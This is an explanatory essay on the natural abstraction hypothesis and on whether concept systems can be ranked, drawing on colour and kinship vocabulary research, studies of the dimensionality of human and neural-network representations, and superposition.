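When Wentworth announced his project to test the hypothesis in 2021, John Maxwell suggested in the comments that the hypothesis combined two ideas. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" is that short summaries work well for a great many purposes. The "unique abstraction hypothesis" is that there is only one natural set of them. Maxwell accepted the first, citing the success of short summaries in science, but doubted the second because there are competing scientific schools. He also noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Zero seems natural to us now, and an AI system might invent equally natural concepts that we haven't thought of.

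Maxwell also questioned whether there is a natural point at which to stop adding detail. Even when you have enough numbers to apply the ideal gas law, you can predict a little better by also measuring the air currents in the box. The benefit of each extra number usually falls, but it needn't fall suddenly or reach zero. A system with more memory than people have might therefore keep more numbers and divide the same gas more finely.

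Another commenter described people solving the same problem with different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators pictured a third island besides the ones they were sailing between, and tracked how its position shifted against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators found maps drawn from above very hard to understand. Both groups had human brains, shared the same ocean and wanted to reach land. This is good evidence that useful concepts aren't unique, at least when they depend on a particular method. It is weaker evidence that any of the concepts were beyond human understanding, since anthropologists eventually worked out what the third island was for.

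If natural abstractions were unique, a system with a concept for some part of the world would have much the same concept as people. If they are only useful, developers have to find the human concept among several that work. Maxwell was still optimistic, because he thought that an AI system could generate enough useful abstractions to include the human ones, and that there might be few enough for developers to search through. Neither he nor Wentworth had measured how many there are.

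### Objections to the mathematics

Jenner, Lang and Chan agreed that abstractions matter for AI safety, but thought the theorems gave much less support to the hypothesis than readers might assume. One of their objections is that the definitions depend on how we choose the variables. For example, two particles might both be near +5 or both be near −5, with a little independent noise in each position. We can tell which case we are in from either position, so the information is redundant. Physicists could just as well describe the same particles by their average position and the distance between them. The average is near +5 or −5, but the distance is near zero in both cases, so knowing one doesn't help us predict the other, and the redundancy disappears even though the particles haven't changed.

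Wentworth replied that the world provides a strongly preferred set of variables, because things mostly affect what is near them. He argued that mixing the states of distant places into one variable therefore makes little sense, and that changing how we describe each place separately makes no difference. One reviewer doubted this, since describing many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it seems reasonable. The disagreement matters because *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the observations.

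Jenner and colleagues also objected that information theory ignores how a system stores information. Some mathematical functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If an AI system stored the output of one of these functions, it would technically have all the information in the input, but no overseer could recover it. Two systems could therefore meet the definition of having the same abstraction and still be unable to translate each other's version. Wentworth said he totally agreed and had mainly been working on this problem.

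Their third complaint is about dimension. Wentworth had written that his results "basically proved" that far-away information has a summary much shorter than the system itself, although he noted that he hadn't yet addressed the summary's dimension. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that the whole claim was about the summary's length. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. His intuitions about physics had led him to assume that perfectly conserved information would be low-dimensional, and he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

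Soares published his review in the same month, March 2023. He shared Wentworth's aims, but found that one of the central theorems held only for an infinite number of variables. He built an example in which the results for larger and larger finite collections didn't approach the result for the infinite one. Since there are only finitely many windows in the world, he couldn't see what the theorem implied about the concept of a window. Wentworth acknowledged that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. The theorems in *Natural Latents* answer much of this objection, because they cover two finite sets of observations and quantify the error.

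Soares also objected to a theorem about when observations have a simple mathematical form. The theorem assumes that a short summary can capture everything the observations reveal about a hidden variable, as the number of heads does for the bias in the coin example. Soares thought this was close to assuming the conclusion, because he wanted an explanation of why short summaries exist. A single hidden number might make all the observations independent, as the bias does for the coin flips, but a learner might still need the full record of observations to estimate it. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" in the theorems.

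Soares guessed that any definition of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows would also include a very large number of others. Which ones a mind noticed would then depend heavily on its design, training and goals. If he is right, there could be many different sets of useful abstractions, and a learner could reach superhuman ability through one of them without its concepts ever coming close to human ones.

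### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many concepts at once instead of a single summary. According to Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation* (2025), the theory's goals and methods are similar to Wentworth's. Classical information theory covers how to store data compactly when you have to store all of it. Condensation also covers how much you have to look up when you need only part of it.

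Suppose three weather stations in one town each send a daily report of whether it rained and whether the station's lamp failed. The rain is the same for all three stations, while the lamps fail independently of the rain and of each other. If each fact is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, one report contains 2 bits of information, any two contain 3, and all three contain 4. We can store the facts in notebooks and count the bits a reader has to look up.

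| Arrangement | To recover one report | To recover two | To recover three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A complete notebook for each station | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for rain, one for each lamp | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum in every column, because it gives rain its own notebook. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. An arrangement can be perfect only if you can work out the contents of each notebook from any single report that uses it, a condition much like redundancy. This is rarely possible with real data. For example, you can estimate a cluster's centre only roughly from one of its points, so a good arrangement will come close to the minimum without reaching it.

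Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same data must agree. For any group of reports, the notebooks that every report in the group needs will together contain the same information in both condensations. When the condensations are imperfect, they agree approximately, and some information may end up in neighbouring notebooks. *Elementary condensation* summarizes the result as roughly that "there is a right answer" about which concepts are in the data.

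The theory allows for concepts at several levels, such as a cluster and a group of clusters, so it is closer to a theory of concept systems than the natural latent theorem is. But it doesn't solve the problem of the gear, because facts that contribute to exactly the same observations go into the same notebook, and the gear's speed and temperature therefore stay together as one block. The theory also requires both systems to start from the same observations. *Condensation and relevance* gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example of something two agents might agree on, which might then lead them to share more abstract concepts. An AI system that has very different senses or divides its inputs differently might not meet this requirement.

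### From theorems to tests

Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as an empirical claim. He planned to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the natural abstractions in any environment. Researchers could then train various systems in that environment and check whether the systems had learned those abstractions and whether people recognised them. In 2023, Jenner and colleagues found it worrying that more than three years of work had produced no major experiments. Wentworth answered that he had run simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to produce results to impress sceptics.

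*Natural Latents* contains proofs and calculations but no experiments on trained networks. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn words from a few examples, that researchers have found apparently human-interpretable concepts inside networks, and that separately trained networks can sometimes be merged. These observations fit the hypothesis, but they don't test whether the shared concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. The convergence could also have other causes, since babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, and many networks learn from data that people produced.

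Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the theory. Besides the papers by Eisenstat and by Wentworth and Lorell, the entry lists a study of whether the representations of different trained networks become more alike. Such comparisons can test convergence without an abstraction thermometer, but they can't show on their own whether the world or the training data made the networks alike.

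## Can systems of concepts be ranked on a single scale?

We can say that a learner starts below people and ends above them only if we can say which of two concept systems is better. Vocabularies are a good test case because we can list all of a language's words for colours or relatives and work out how well they serve its speakers.

### Eight shades of grey

Suppose there are eight equally common shades of grey, numbered 1 to 8 from dark to light. A speaker sees one and says a word, and a listener guesses the number. We score the vocabulary by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the guess and the true number. The listener's best guess is therefore the average of the shades the word covers. If one word covers all eight shades, the best guess is 4.5 and the error is 5.25. If one word covers 1–4 and another covers 5–8, the error falls to 1.25. Four words, each covering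 two neighbouring shades, reduce it to 0.25.

A second word can also be almost useless. If one word covers the odd shades and the other the even ones, the error is 5. But more than one split works well. Separating shades 1–3 from 4–8 gives an error of 1.5, nearly as low as the best split's.

More words usually take more effort to learn and use. We can measure this effort by the number of bits of information that a word gives about the shade, which is 0 for a vocabulary of one word, 1 for two equally common words and 2 for four. To rank the vocabularies, we then have to decide how many extra bits we would accept for a given reduction in error. Each total below is the number of bits plus a weight times the error, and lower is better.

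| Vocabulary | Bits | Error | Total, weight 0.1 | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 5.25 | 0.53 | 2.63 | 10.50 |
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.63 | 3.50 |
| 1–3 and 4–8 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 3.95 |
| Odd and even | 1 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 11.00 |
| Four pairs | 2 | 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.13 | 2.50 |

Odd-and-even ranks below the equal halves, 1–4 and 5–8, at every weight because it is equally complex and has a larger error. Most of the other comparisons depend on the weight. One word ranks first at 0.1, the equal halves at 0.5 and the four pairs at 2. The systems can be ranked on a single scale only after someone has chosen a weight.

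Even with a fixed weight, very different vocabularies can score equally well. Arrange eight hues in a circle, with 8 next to 1. There are four ways to cut the circle into two equal arcs, and by symmetry they all have the same complexity and the same error. Suppose one language splits 1–4 from 5–8 and another splits 3–6 from 7–2. If you know a hue's name in the first language, you have a 50% chance of guessing its name in the second. If people used one of the four splits and a learner found one at random, the learner would match people only a quarter of the time, even though its split would always be just as good as theirs.

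### The information bottleneck

Colours don't come numbered from 1 to 8, so measuring real colour vocabularies takes a more general version of this trade-off. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used one called the information bottleneck. They treat a language as a rule that gives the probability of each word for each colour. The best language is the one that minimises

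F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

Here U is the colour, W is the word, and M is the meaning the speaker has in mind. People can't distinguish very similar colours, so the meaning is a probability distribution around the colour. The distribution is defined over a three-dimensional space where the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

The first term, I(M;W), is the language's complexity, the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. It is zero if one word covers everything and largest if every meaning has its own word. The second, I(W;U), is accuracy, the number of bits a word gives the listener about the colour itself. The parameter β is the number of bits of complexity we would accept for one more bit of accuracy.

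A word depends on the colour only through the speaker's blurred meaning, so accuracy can't exceed complexity. This means that when β is 1 or less, no language can do better than one with a single word for everything. As β rises above 1, extra categories begin to add enough accuracy to justify their complexity, and they appear one after another until eventually every colour has its own word. Each value of β has a best language, and plotting the accuracy of these languages against their complexity gives a curve. No possible language is more accurate than a language on the curve with the same complexity.

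A single number, β, gives a language's position on the curve, but it doesn't measure how good the language is. A language with three colour words and one with eleven can both be on the curve, each the best possible for its β.

The blur affects the ranking too. If speakers perceived the eight greys perfectly, the information bottleneck would score odd-and-even as highly as the two halves, because either vocabulary gives exactly one bit about the shade. Mutual information, the quantity in both terms, doesn't depend on whether 3 is closer to 4 than to 7. If a speaker might confuse 3 with 2 or 4, "odd" gives the listener much less information, while "dark" is still reliable for most shades. The method therefore ranks categories made of neighbouring colours higher only because Zaslavsky and colleagues specified which colours are neighbours for people.

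### How close are real colour vocabularies to the curve?

Zaslavsky and colleagues took most of their data from the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. They added English, then found the β at which each language came closest to the best possible value of F. The languages fell short of that value by only 0.18 bits on average, and their values of β averaged 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

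Being close to optimal would mean little if almost any sensible vocabulary were too. To check, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by rotating its categories around the hues, which moved the borders but kept their shape. 93% of the real languages were closer to optimal than all 39 of their variants, and the rest were closer than most of theirs.

They also compared each language with the best language at the same β. Their measure of dissimilarity is 0 for identical vocabularies and 1 for vocabularies that give no information about each other. On the circle of eight hues, two splits that differ by a quarter turn score 1, and two that differ by a single hue still score 0.81. Real languages averaged 0.18. So β alone recovers much of how a language divides up 330 chips, which is good evidence that the colour vocabularies people use are effectively low-dimensional.

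The result depends partly on how often people need to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data, though they tested the estimate on languages they had left out. When they instead assumed that people talk about all colours equally often, the efficiency loss rose only from 0.18 to 0.24, but the dissimilarity rose from 0.18 to 0.39. The model also differs from real languages at the simple end of the curve, where it predicts a prominent yellow category, while real languages of that complexity mainly have black, white and red.

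### Efficient vocabularies that no surveyed language resembles

Real languages could all be near the curve even if some systems near the curve are unlike any real language. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies with three to ten categories. They chose a random central colour for each category and made its word most likely to be used for colours near that centre. They kept only vocabularies within the range of complexity found in the World Color Survey, 0.84 to 2.65 bits.

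All the artificial vocabularies were close to the curve, yet 38% of them had a dissimilarity of at least 0.29 from even the most similar surveyed language, and these tended to be more efficient than the human ones. The greys showed the same pattern, since splitting them into 1–3 and 4–8 was nearly as good as the best split. The best vocabularies form a thin line, but a great many different ones are possible just below it. A learner with a fixed β that accepts no inefficiency would have to end up near the line, but one that stops when its vocabulary is good enough could have colour words unlike any that people use.

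Carlsson and colleagues then looked for something that would favour the human vocabularies over the others. They trained pairs of small neural networks to describe colours to each other. Each pair first learned from words produced by the previous pair. The resulting vocabularies tended to be more human-like than the random ones, and they stayed within the human range of complexity even when the networks could use 100 words. The results were less clear when the networks only passed words down or only communicated. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't explain the form of human colour vocabularies. The way people learn and use words seems to matter too, and an AI system may learn and use its concepts quite differently. The networks also had the benefit of receiving colours as points in the human perceptual space.

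### Words for relatives

Kinship terms offer a test in a domain without a ready-made perceptual space. The anthropologist George Murdock compiled the kinship systems of 566 languages, and the records for 487 of them are complete enough to show how speakers name 56 relatives in the family trees of a woman and a man. Researchers measured a system's complexity by the number of rules needed to build its terms from basic ideas such as "parent" and "female". They measured how much information its terms leave out by the average number of extra bits a listener needs to work out which relative the speaker means. For example, "my grandmother" leaves out one bit if the speaker is equally likely to mean either grandmother.

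Most of the real systems were near the frontier, where no alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They also usually did better than variants that swapped the terms for one group of relatives, such as siblings, with those for another.

But two systems near the frontier often can't be ranked against each other. English needs 15 rules for its kinship terms, while Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, needs 24. The Northern Paiute terms give the listener more information. For example, each of the four grandparents has a separate term. Which system is better depends on whether a speaker values simplicity or precision more.

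Complexity also doesn't determine which system a language has. The 487 languages have 410 distinct systems, and the most common occurs only six times. Complexity is a whole number of rules, so even if the systems were spread over 100 different values, at least five would share a value. These 410 systems are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁵⁵ possible ones, so the trade-off could exclude almost all possible systems and still leave hundreds of ways to name relatives.

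Levinson (2012), in a commentary on this work, pointed out that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship systems. This affects the ranking as well as the explanation, because the calculation used English and German texts to estimate how often people everywhere mention each relative. In a society where men inherit from their mother's brother, people probably need to distinguish him from other uncles more often than English or German speakers do. The information bottleneck has the same difficulty. According to *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), which extends the method to kinship, existing applications often rely on ad hoc choices.

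### Where language models fall

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, placed language models on the same colour curve. They asked 39 models to name the 330 chips with English colour terms, giving the colours as numbers or, for models that accept them, as images. Many of the models' vocabularies were simpler than English speakers'. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English, but no model matched it exactly. Two other models, versions of Olmo 2 and Qwen 2.5, divided the colours more like some small languages in the World Color Survey than like English.

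A model could do well at this by repeating what English speakers have written about colours. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore gave four of the better models made-up words, assigned to colours at random, and told them only that the numbers were "features". Each model saw some examples and labelled all 330 chips, and a sample of its labels became the examples for the next round. After about four rounds, the vocabularies were close to the curve and had become more like human ones. Only Gemini 2.0 ended up with vocabularies across the whole human range of complexity. The other three converged on simple ones, perhaps because they were worse at learning from dozens of examples at once.

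This supports the idea that quite different learners approach the same curve. But the models had trained on human text and received the colours in sRGB, a standard coding for computer screens, so the result doesn't show that a learner with no human influence would approach it too. Imel and Zaslavsky also found that when the models were given coordinates that match human perception more closely, all of them did poorly at naming colours as English speakers do, and they took this as a key difference between how models and people represent colour.

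Colour is an unusually simple domain. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined 1,049 everyday items, such as robins and chairs, that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in classic experiments. For each of more than 40 models, they used the k-means algorithm to divide the model's representations of these items into as many clusters as there were human categories. The clusters from a typical model's best layer scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

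The models matched people's judgments much less closely on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representation of each item was to that of its category's name, and for most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. Two systems can thus sort items into fairly similar categories but differ in which members are most typical, and comparing only the categories would miss this difference.

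Shani and colleagues also scored the human categories and the models' clusters on a single scale, the sum of the bits needed to identify an item's category and the average spread of items within a category. The models' clusters scored better at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

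I don't think this comparison can support that conclusion. The spread is a distance between a model's own representations, and k-means looks for the clusters with the smallest spread, so human categories were always likely to score worse. Similarly, splitting the shades into 1–3 and 4–8 scores worse than splitting them into equal halves when we measure error on a scale that spaces the shades evenly. If people perceived a large gap between shades 3 and 4, their split could be the better one. The colour studies measured distance by human perception and found human categories nearly optimal, so which categories score better can depend on whether we use the model's distances or people's.

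Even an agreed measure of efficiency might not track ability. Shani and colleagues report no correlation between models' scores on their measure and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two coefficients they give (−0.20 and 0.51) have opposite signs, so it is safest to treat the relationship as unclear.

### Grue, whales and onions

All these rankings start from some idea of which things are similar or which definitions are simple. Philosophers have long argued about where such ideas come from and whether some can be better than others.

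In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Roughly, something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both concepts equally well. But someone who uses "green" expects emeralds first examined after that date to be green, while someone who uses "grue" expects them to be blue.

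Goodman pointed out that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words you start with. If you start with "green" and "blue", you have to mention a date to define "grue". But suppose "bleen" means the reverse of "grue", blue before the date and green after it. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. The kinship measure has the same weakness, since it counts rules from a fixed list of basic ideas. If "mother" were on the list, English would need at most 14 rules instead of 15.

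Past performance can't produce a complete ranking, because two concept systems can tie on every test so far and differ on the next one. Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" concepts, those that people have often used successfully in predictions. This favors human concepts, but an AI system with a different history might have different entrenched concepts and could defend them the same way.

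In a 1969 essay on natural kinds, W. V. Quine asked why human judgements of similarity work as well as they do. He argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection favoured those whose sense led to successful predictions. This would explain why nobody is tempted to use "grue". It also suggests that our sense of similarity may work less well for purposes unrelated to our ancestors' survival. People readily notice similarities in colour, which are useful for finding food, but Quine thought colour mattered little to basic physics.

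Quine thought people could improve on their inborn sense of similarity. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish and grouped marsupial mice with kangaroos instead of with ordinary mice. He also thought that different sciences need different standards of similarity. On his view, we can rank concepts by how well they support predictions in a particular science, but a system of concepts that is better for zoology could be worse for chemistry. An AI system that surpassed people in one science might have abandoned everyday concepts in that science but kept them for ordinary objects.

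John Dupré went further in the 1980s and argued that several classifications of the same things can be equally legitimate. Botanists at the time put onions and garlic in the lily family, but a cook has no reason to group onions with lilies and good reason to distinguish onions from garlic. The cook isn't mistaken, because onions share ancestry with some plants and a use in cooking with others, and the two similarities are equally real. Biologists also disagree among themselves about how to define a species. Some define it by interbreeding, which doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually, and others define it by ancestry.

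If Dupré is right, no single ranking exists even for a learner with unlimited data and computing power, because the cook's classification and the botanist's are each best for a different purpose. Some classifications would still be poor by any standard, such as a cook's sorting vegetables by the number of letters in their names. A system can also have more than one classification, just as many people know both that an onion is a vegetable and which plants it is related to. A highly capable system that served many purposes could have all the human classifications along with many others, but one trained mainly for a few narrow purposes would have less need to learn them.

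## How many dimensions do learned representations have?

One number can roughly locate a language's colour vocabulary, but colours differ in only three perceptual dimensions. Objects such as cats and chainsaws differ in many more ways. Researchers' estimates of how many dimensions people and neural networks use to represent such objects range from about ten to tens of millions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they count dimensions.

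### Variance, participation ratio and neighbours

Suppose a network turns each photograph into a list of 1,000 numbers, so that a set of photographs forms a cloud of points in a 1,000-dimensional space. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, as measured by their variance. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. We can then count how many of these directions it takes to capture a chosen share of the total variance.

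If a cloud's variances run 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, they add up to about 7.49. The first ten add up to 2.93, or 39% of the total. Capturing half the variance takes 24 components and capturing 90% takes 473, so the count depends heavily on the share of variance we choose to capture.

The participation ratio doesn't need a threshold. It is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares:

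participation ratio = (v₁ + v₂ + … )² / (v₁² + v₂² + … )

If 20 variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly 20. In the 1/n cloud it is 7.49²/1.64, or about 34. The first 34 directions capture only 55% of the variance, so a ratio of 34 doesn't mean that 34 directions are enough. Squaring makes the large variances dominate, so deleting the 500 directions with the smallest variances would lower the ratio only to 28.

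A nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances between points instead of variances. If points lie evenly along a line, we have to go twice as far from any of them to find twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet we have to go √2, or about 1.41, times as far, and in d dimensions the factor is 2 to the power 1/d. We can therefore divide the distance from a point to its 20th nearest neighbour by the distance to its 10th, and solve for d. A ratio of 1.07 means about ten dimensions.

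The number of dimensions depends on the scale at which it is measured, as *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) explains. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional for most purposes but three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness. Noise can likewise inflate an estimate based on very close neighbours, and curvature can distort one based on distant neighbours, so researchers look for a range of distances over which the estimate stays roughly constant.

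These measures can disagree in either direction. For example, the angle θ of a dial's hand can be described by 20 numbers: the cosine and sine of θ, of 2θ, and so on up to 10θ. Over a full turn, all 20 numbers vary equally and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 20. But the points they define lie on a closed curve, and one number, the angle, is enough to locate any of them.

| Cloud | Share of variance in first ten components | Components for 90% | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
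|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent directions, nth variance 1/n | 39% | 473 | 34 | 1,000 |
| Dial described by 20 numbers | 50% | 18 | 20 | 1 |

A nearest-neighbour estimate would approach the 1,000 in the first row only with unlimited data. An estimate from a real dataset would be far lower, because even a grid with two points along each of 1,000 directions would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points.

### Sixty-six dimensions for everyday objects

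The best-known evidence for few dimensions comes from *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which used data from people who looked at photographs of three objects and chose the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a hammer, for example, most people would choose the hammer.

Their model scores every object on a set of unnamed properties, with each score zero or higher. To compare two objects, it multiplies their scores on each property and adds up the results. Given three objects, it predicts that people will pair the two most similar and reject the third. Training adjusts the scores to match people's choices, while a penalty pushes as many scores as possible to zero, so properties that explain little disappear.

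With 1.46 million choices about 1,854 objects, 49 dimensions remained. Most were easy to name, with labels such as "colourful" and "animal-related". In *From fluffy to valuable*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, Hebart said that "surprisingly few dimensions" are enough to characterise all the objects around us.

The number rose with more data. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) found 66 dimensions using 4.70 million choices about the same objects. The full list in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) includes "metallic or artificial", "valuable or precious" and "repetitive or spiky".

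The 17 extra dimensions did not improve overall accuracy. The new model correctly predicted 64.1% of choices it hadn't seen, and the old one 64.6%. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 68%. But some of the new dimensions made finer distinctions. One separated "plant-related" from "green", and another picked out desserts among foods. The new model also predicted similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles better than the old one in seven of the eight data sets that Hebart and colleagues used as a check.

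The task favours coarse distinctions. The objects fall into 27 broad categories, such as animals, food and furniture. If the categories were equally large, only one in 729 random sets of three would come entirely from the same category. Most choices therefore depend on broad differences, such as that between a hammer and a dog, and very few require people to compare three kinds of dog. Contier (2024) makes the related point that the task identifies the minimal information people need to distinguish objects.

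Materials took more dimensions to describe when people compared only materials than when they compared whole objects. Only a few of the 66 object dimensions, such as "metallic", "textile" and "wood-related", are about what things are made of. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the same method to 600 photographs of materials, with over 1.8 million judgements, and found 36 dimensions.

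### Equal counts, different dimensions

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from a language model and from a model that also accepts images. They again found 66 dimensions that people could interpret, and concluded that the models' representations were similar to human ones but not identical. The models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), so the results describe systems several generations old.

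Language models learn from human descriptions of these same objects, so some similarity is unsurprising. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the representations of the language model LLaMA3-70B to predict which object people would reject. The predictions were less accurate than the limit set by disagreement between people. The model's representations also diverged from human judgements on dimensions that depend on sight, as we might expect.

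An image classifier allows a cleaner comparison because the only text it learns from is its category labels. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) examines a 4,096-coordinate layer of VGG-16, a network from 2014. The paper calculates which image the network would reject from each of 20 million sets of three, then uses the same method to fit dimensions to these choices and to the 4.7 million human ones.

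The network had 70 dimensions and people had 68. (The human figure differs from Hebart's 66 because the fitting method was slightly different.) The overall correlation between VGG-16's similarity judgements and people's was only 0.55, so the similar counts don't mean that the two divide up objects in much the same way. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the rest matched less and less well. Mahner and colleagues needed 40 of the network's dimensions to capture 95% of what its judgements could explain about human ones, so a few shared dimensions can't account for all the agreement.

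Even dimensions with the same name could differ. Animals scored consistently high on the human animal dimension. Some animals scored very low on the network's closest equivalent, while cages and mesh scored high, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. Raters judged most human dimensions to be about meaning, such as "food-related", and many of the network's to be visual, such as "round", or a mix of the two. People and the network often chose the same odd one out for different reasons.

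The method can also miss rare properties. It starts with 150 dimensions and removes any that clearly apply to fewer than five objects. A distinction that matters for only four of the 1,854 objects therefore cannot get its own dimension, however important it is for those four.

### Twenty numbers per concept

*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CATS Net, that uses even fewer dimensions. It learns a list of 20 numbers for each of 1,000 categories of image. A standard image network first describes each photograph with 2,048 features. To judge whether the photograph shows an apple, CATS Net uses the 20 numbers for "apple" to set how much to strengthen or weaken each feature, then answers yes or no. Its accuracy on new photographs ranged from 86% to 100%, depending on the category, compared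 with 50% for guessing.

This shows that 20 numbers are enough to select a concept, which is much easier than describing one. Ten yes-or-no digits can give 1,000 categories different codes, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. When Guo and colleagues replaced the learned lists with fixed random ones, accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Random numbers contain no information about apples, so that information must have been in the 2,048 features and the network's other settings. Learning the lists mattered much more when the network had fewer layers, where accuracy was 79% with random lists and 95% with learned ones.

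The researchers also chose the number 20 themselves, after trying 10, 20 and 100. The learned lists did cluster, with animals near other animals and furniture near other furniture. But when Guo and colleagues averaged the similarities between categories over 30 trained networks and compared them with Hebart's 49 human dimensions, the correlation was 0.29. Individual networks typically reached only 0.06 to 0.07. All the concepts could be shown in a photograph, so abstract ones such as justice and betrayal were not tested.

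### Brains and networks that use many dimensions

In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues reported that activity in the visual cortex of mice has many dimensions. They recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice looked at 2,800 natural images, and showed each image twice to separate repeatable responses from noise. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n, as in the worked example. Hundreds of directions each contained a little information about the images, so there was no obvious place to stop counting dimensions.

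Their mathematical analysis suggests why the variances don't fall more slowly than that. If they did, a tiny change in an image could cause a drastic change in the response. To distinguish as many images as possible while still responding similarly to similar ones, a brain should have variances that fall only slightly faster than 1/n. The recordings came from an early stage of vision, so they are better evidence of how brains store detail than of how they form concepts.

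Artificial networks may also benefit from many dimensions. In a 2024 study of image networks, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that those with higher participation ratios were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people, and at learning new categories of image. The study compared existing networks, so it doesn't prove that the extra dimensions caused their better performance.

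Cheng and colleagues instead used nearest neighbours to estimate the intrinsic dimension of representations in language models. They gave five models passages of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and examined the last token's representation in each of 32 layers. In most of the models, intrinsic dimension rose from around the sixth or seventh layer and fell again by the twentieth. It was within this peak that a simple classifier could first reliably tell from a layer's representations whether a sentence was grammatical or made sense. These layers had also lost much of the information about surface details such as sentence length. When they shuffled the words in the text, the dimension stayed low in every layer, so the peak seems to come from processing language and not just from handling varied input.

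Cheng and colleagues call this a "high-dimensional" phase, but the estimates were in the tens, while the models had 4,096 coordinates available, so someone could also cite the result as evidence of few dimensions. The estimates may be too low, because each one used 10,000 passages. That is only enough to fill a grid with two points along each of about 13 directions, and nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate dimension when data are this sparse.

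It is also unclear whether more dimensions make a model better. Models with higher peaks tended to predict text more accurately, but the relationship could be due to chance (a correlation of −0.46 between peak height and prediction error, p = 0.09). An earlier peak was more closely associated with accurate prediction. Cheng and colleagues note that other studies, mainly of vision, have linked *low* dimension to good performance on new inputs, because it makes representations more robust to noise.

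### Superposition

A network can represent more features than it has coordinates. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described how this works in small networks and called it superposition.

Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but a network could assign five features to directions 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31. The network can then identify the feature by ignoring any reading below 0.5.

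The scheme fails if features occur together. Suppose two features are present whose directions are 144 degrees apart, and an absent feature's direction lies halfway between them. The two present features partly cancel, so each has a readout of only 0.19, while the absent feature has a readout of 0.62. The network would detect the absent feature and miss the two present ones. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at a time.

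It works much better with more coordinates. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 coordinates typically overlap by only about 1/64, and even the closest pair among a million random directions would be about 84 degrees apart. If 100 other features are present at strength 1, they typically disturb a reading by about 0.16, which is easy to ignore, but with 4,096 others the disturbance is as large as the signal. Most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences, so a language model could plausibly store millions of features this way.

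Principal components can't reveal this. A cloud in 4,096 coordinates has at most 4,096 components, however many features the network stores.

### Dictionaries with millions of features

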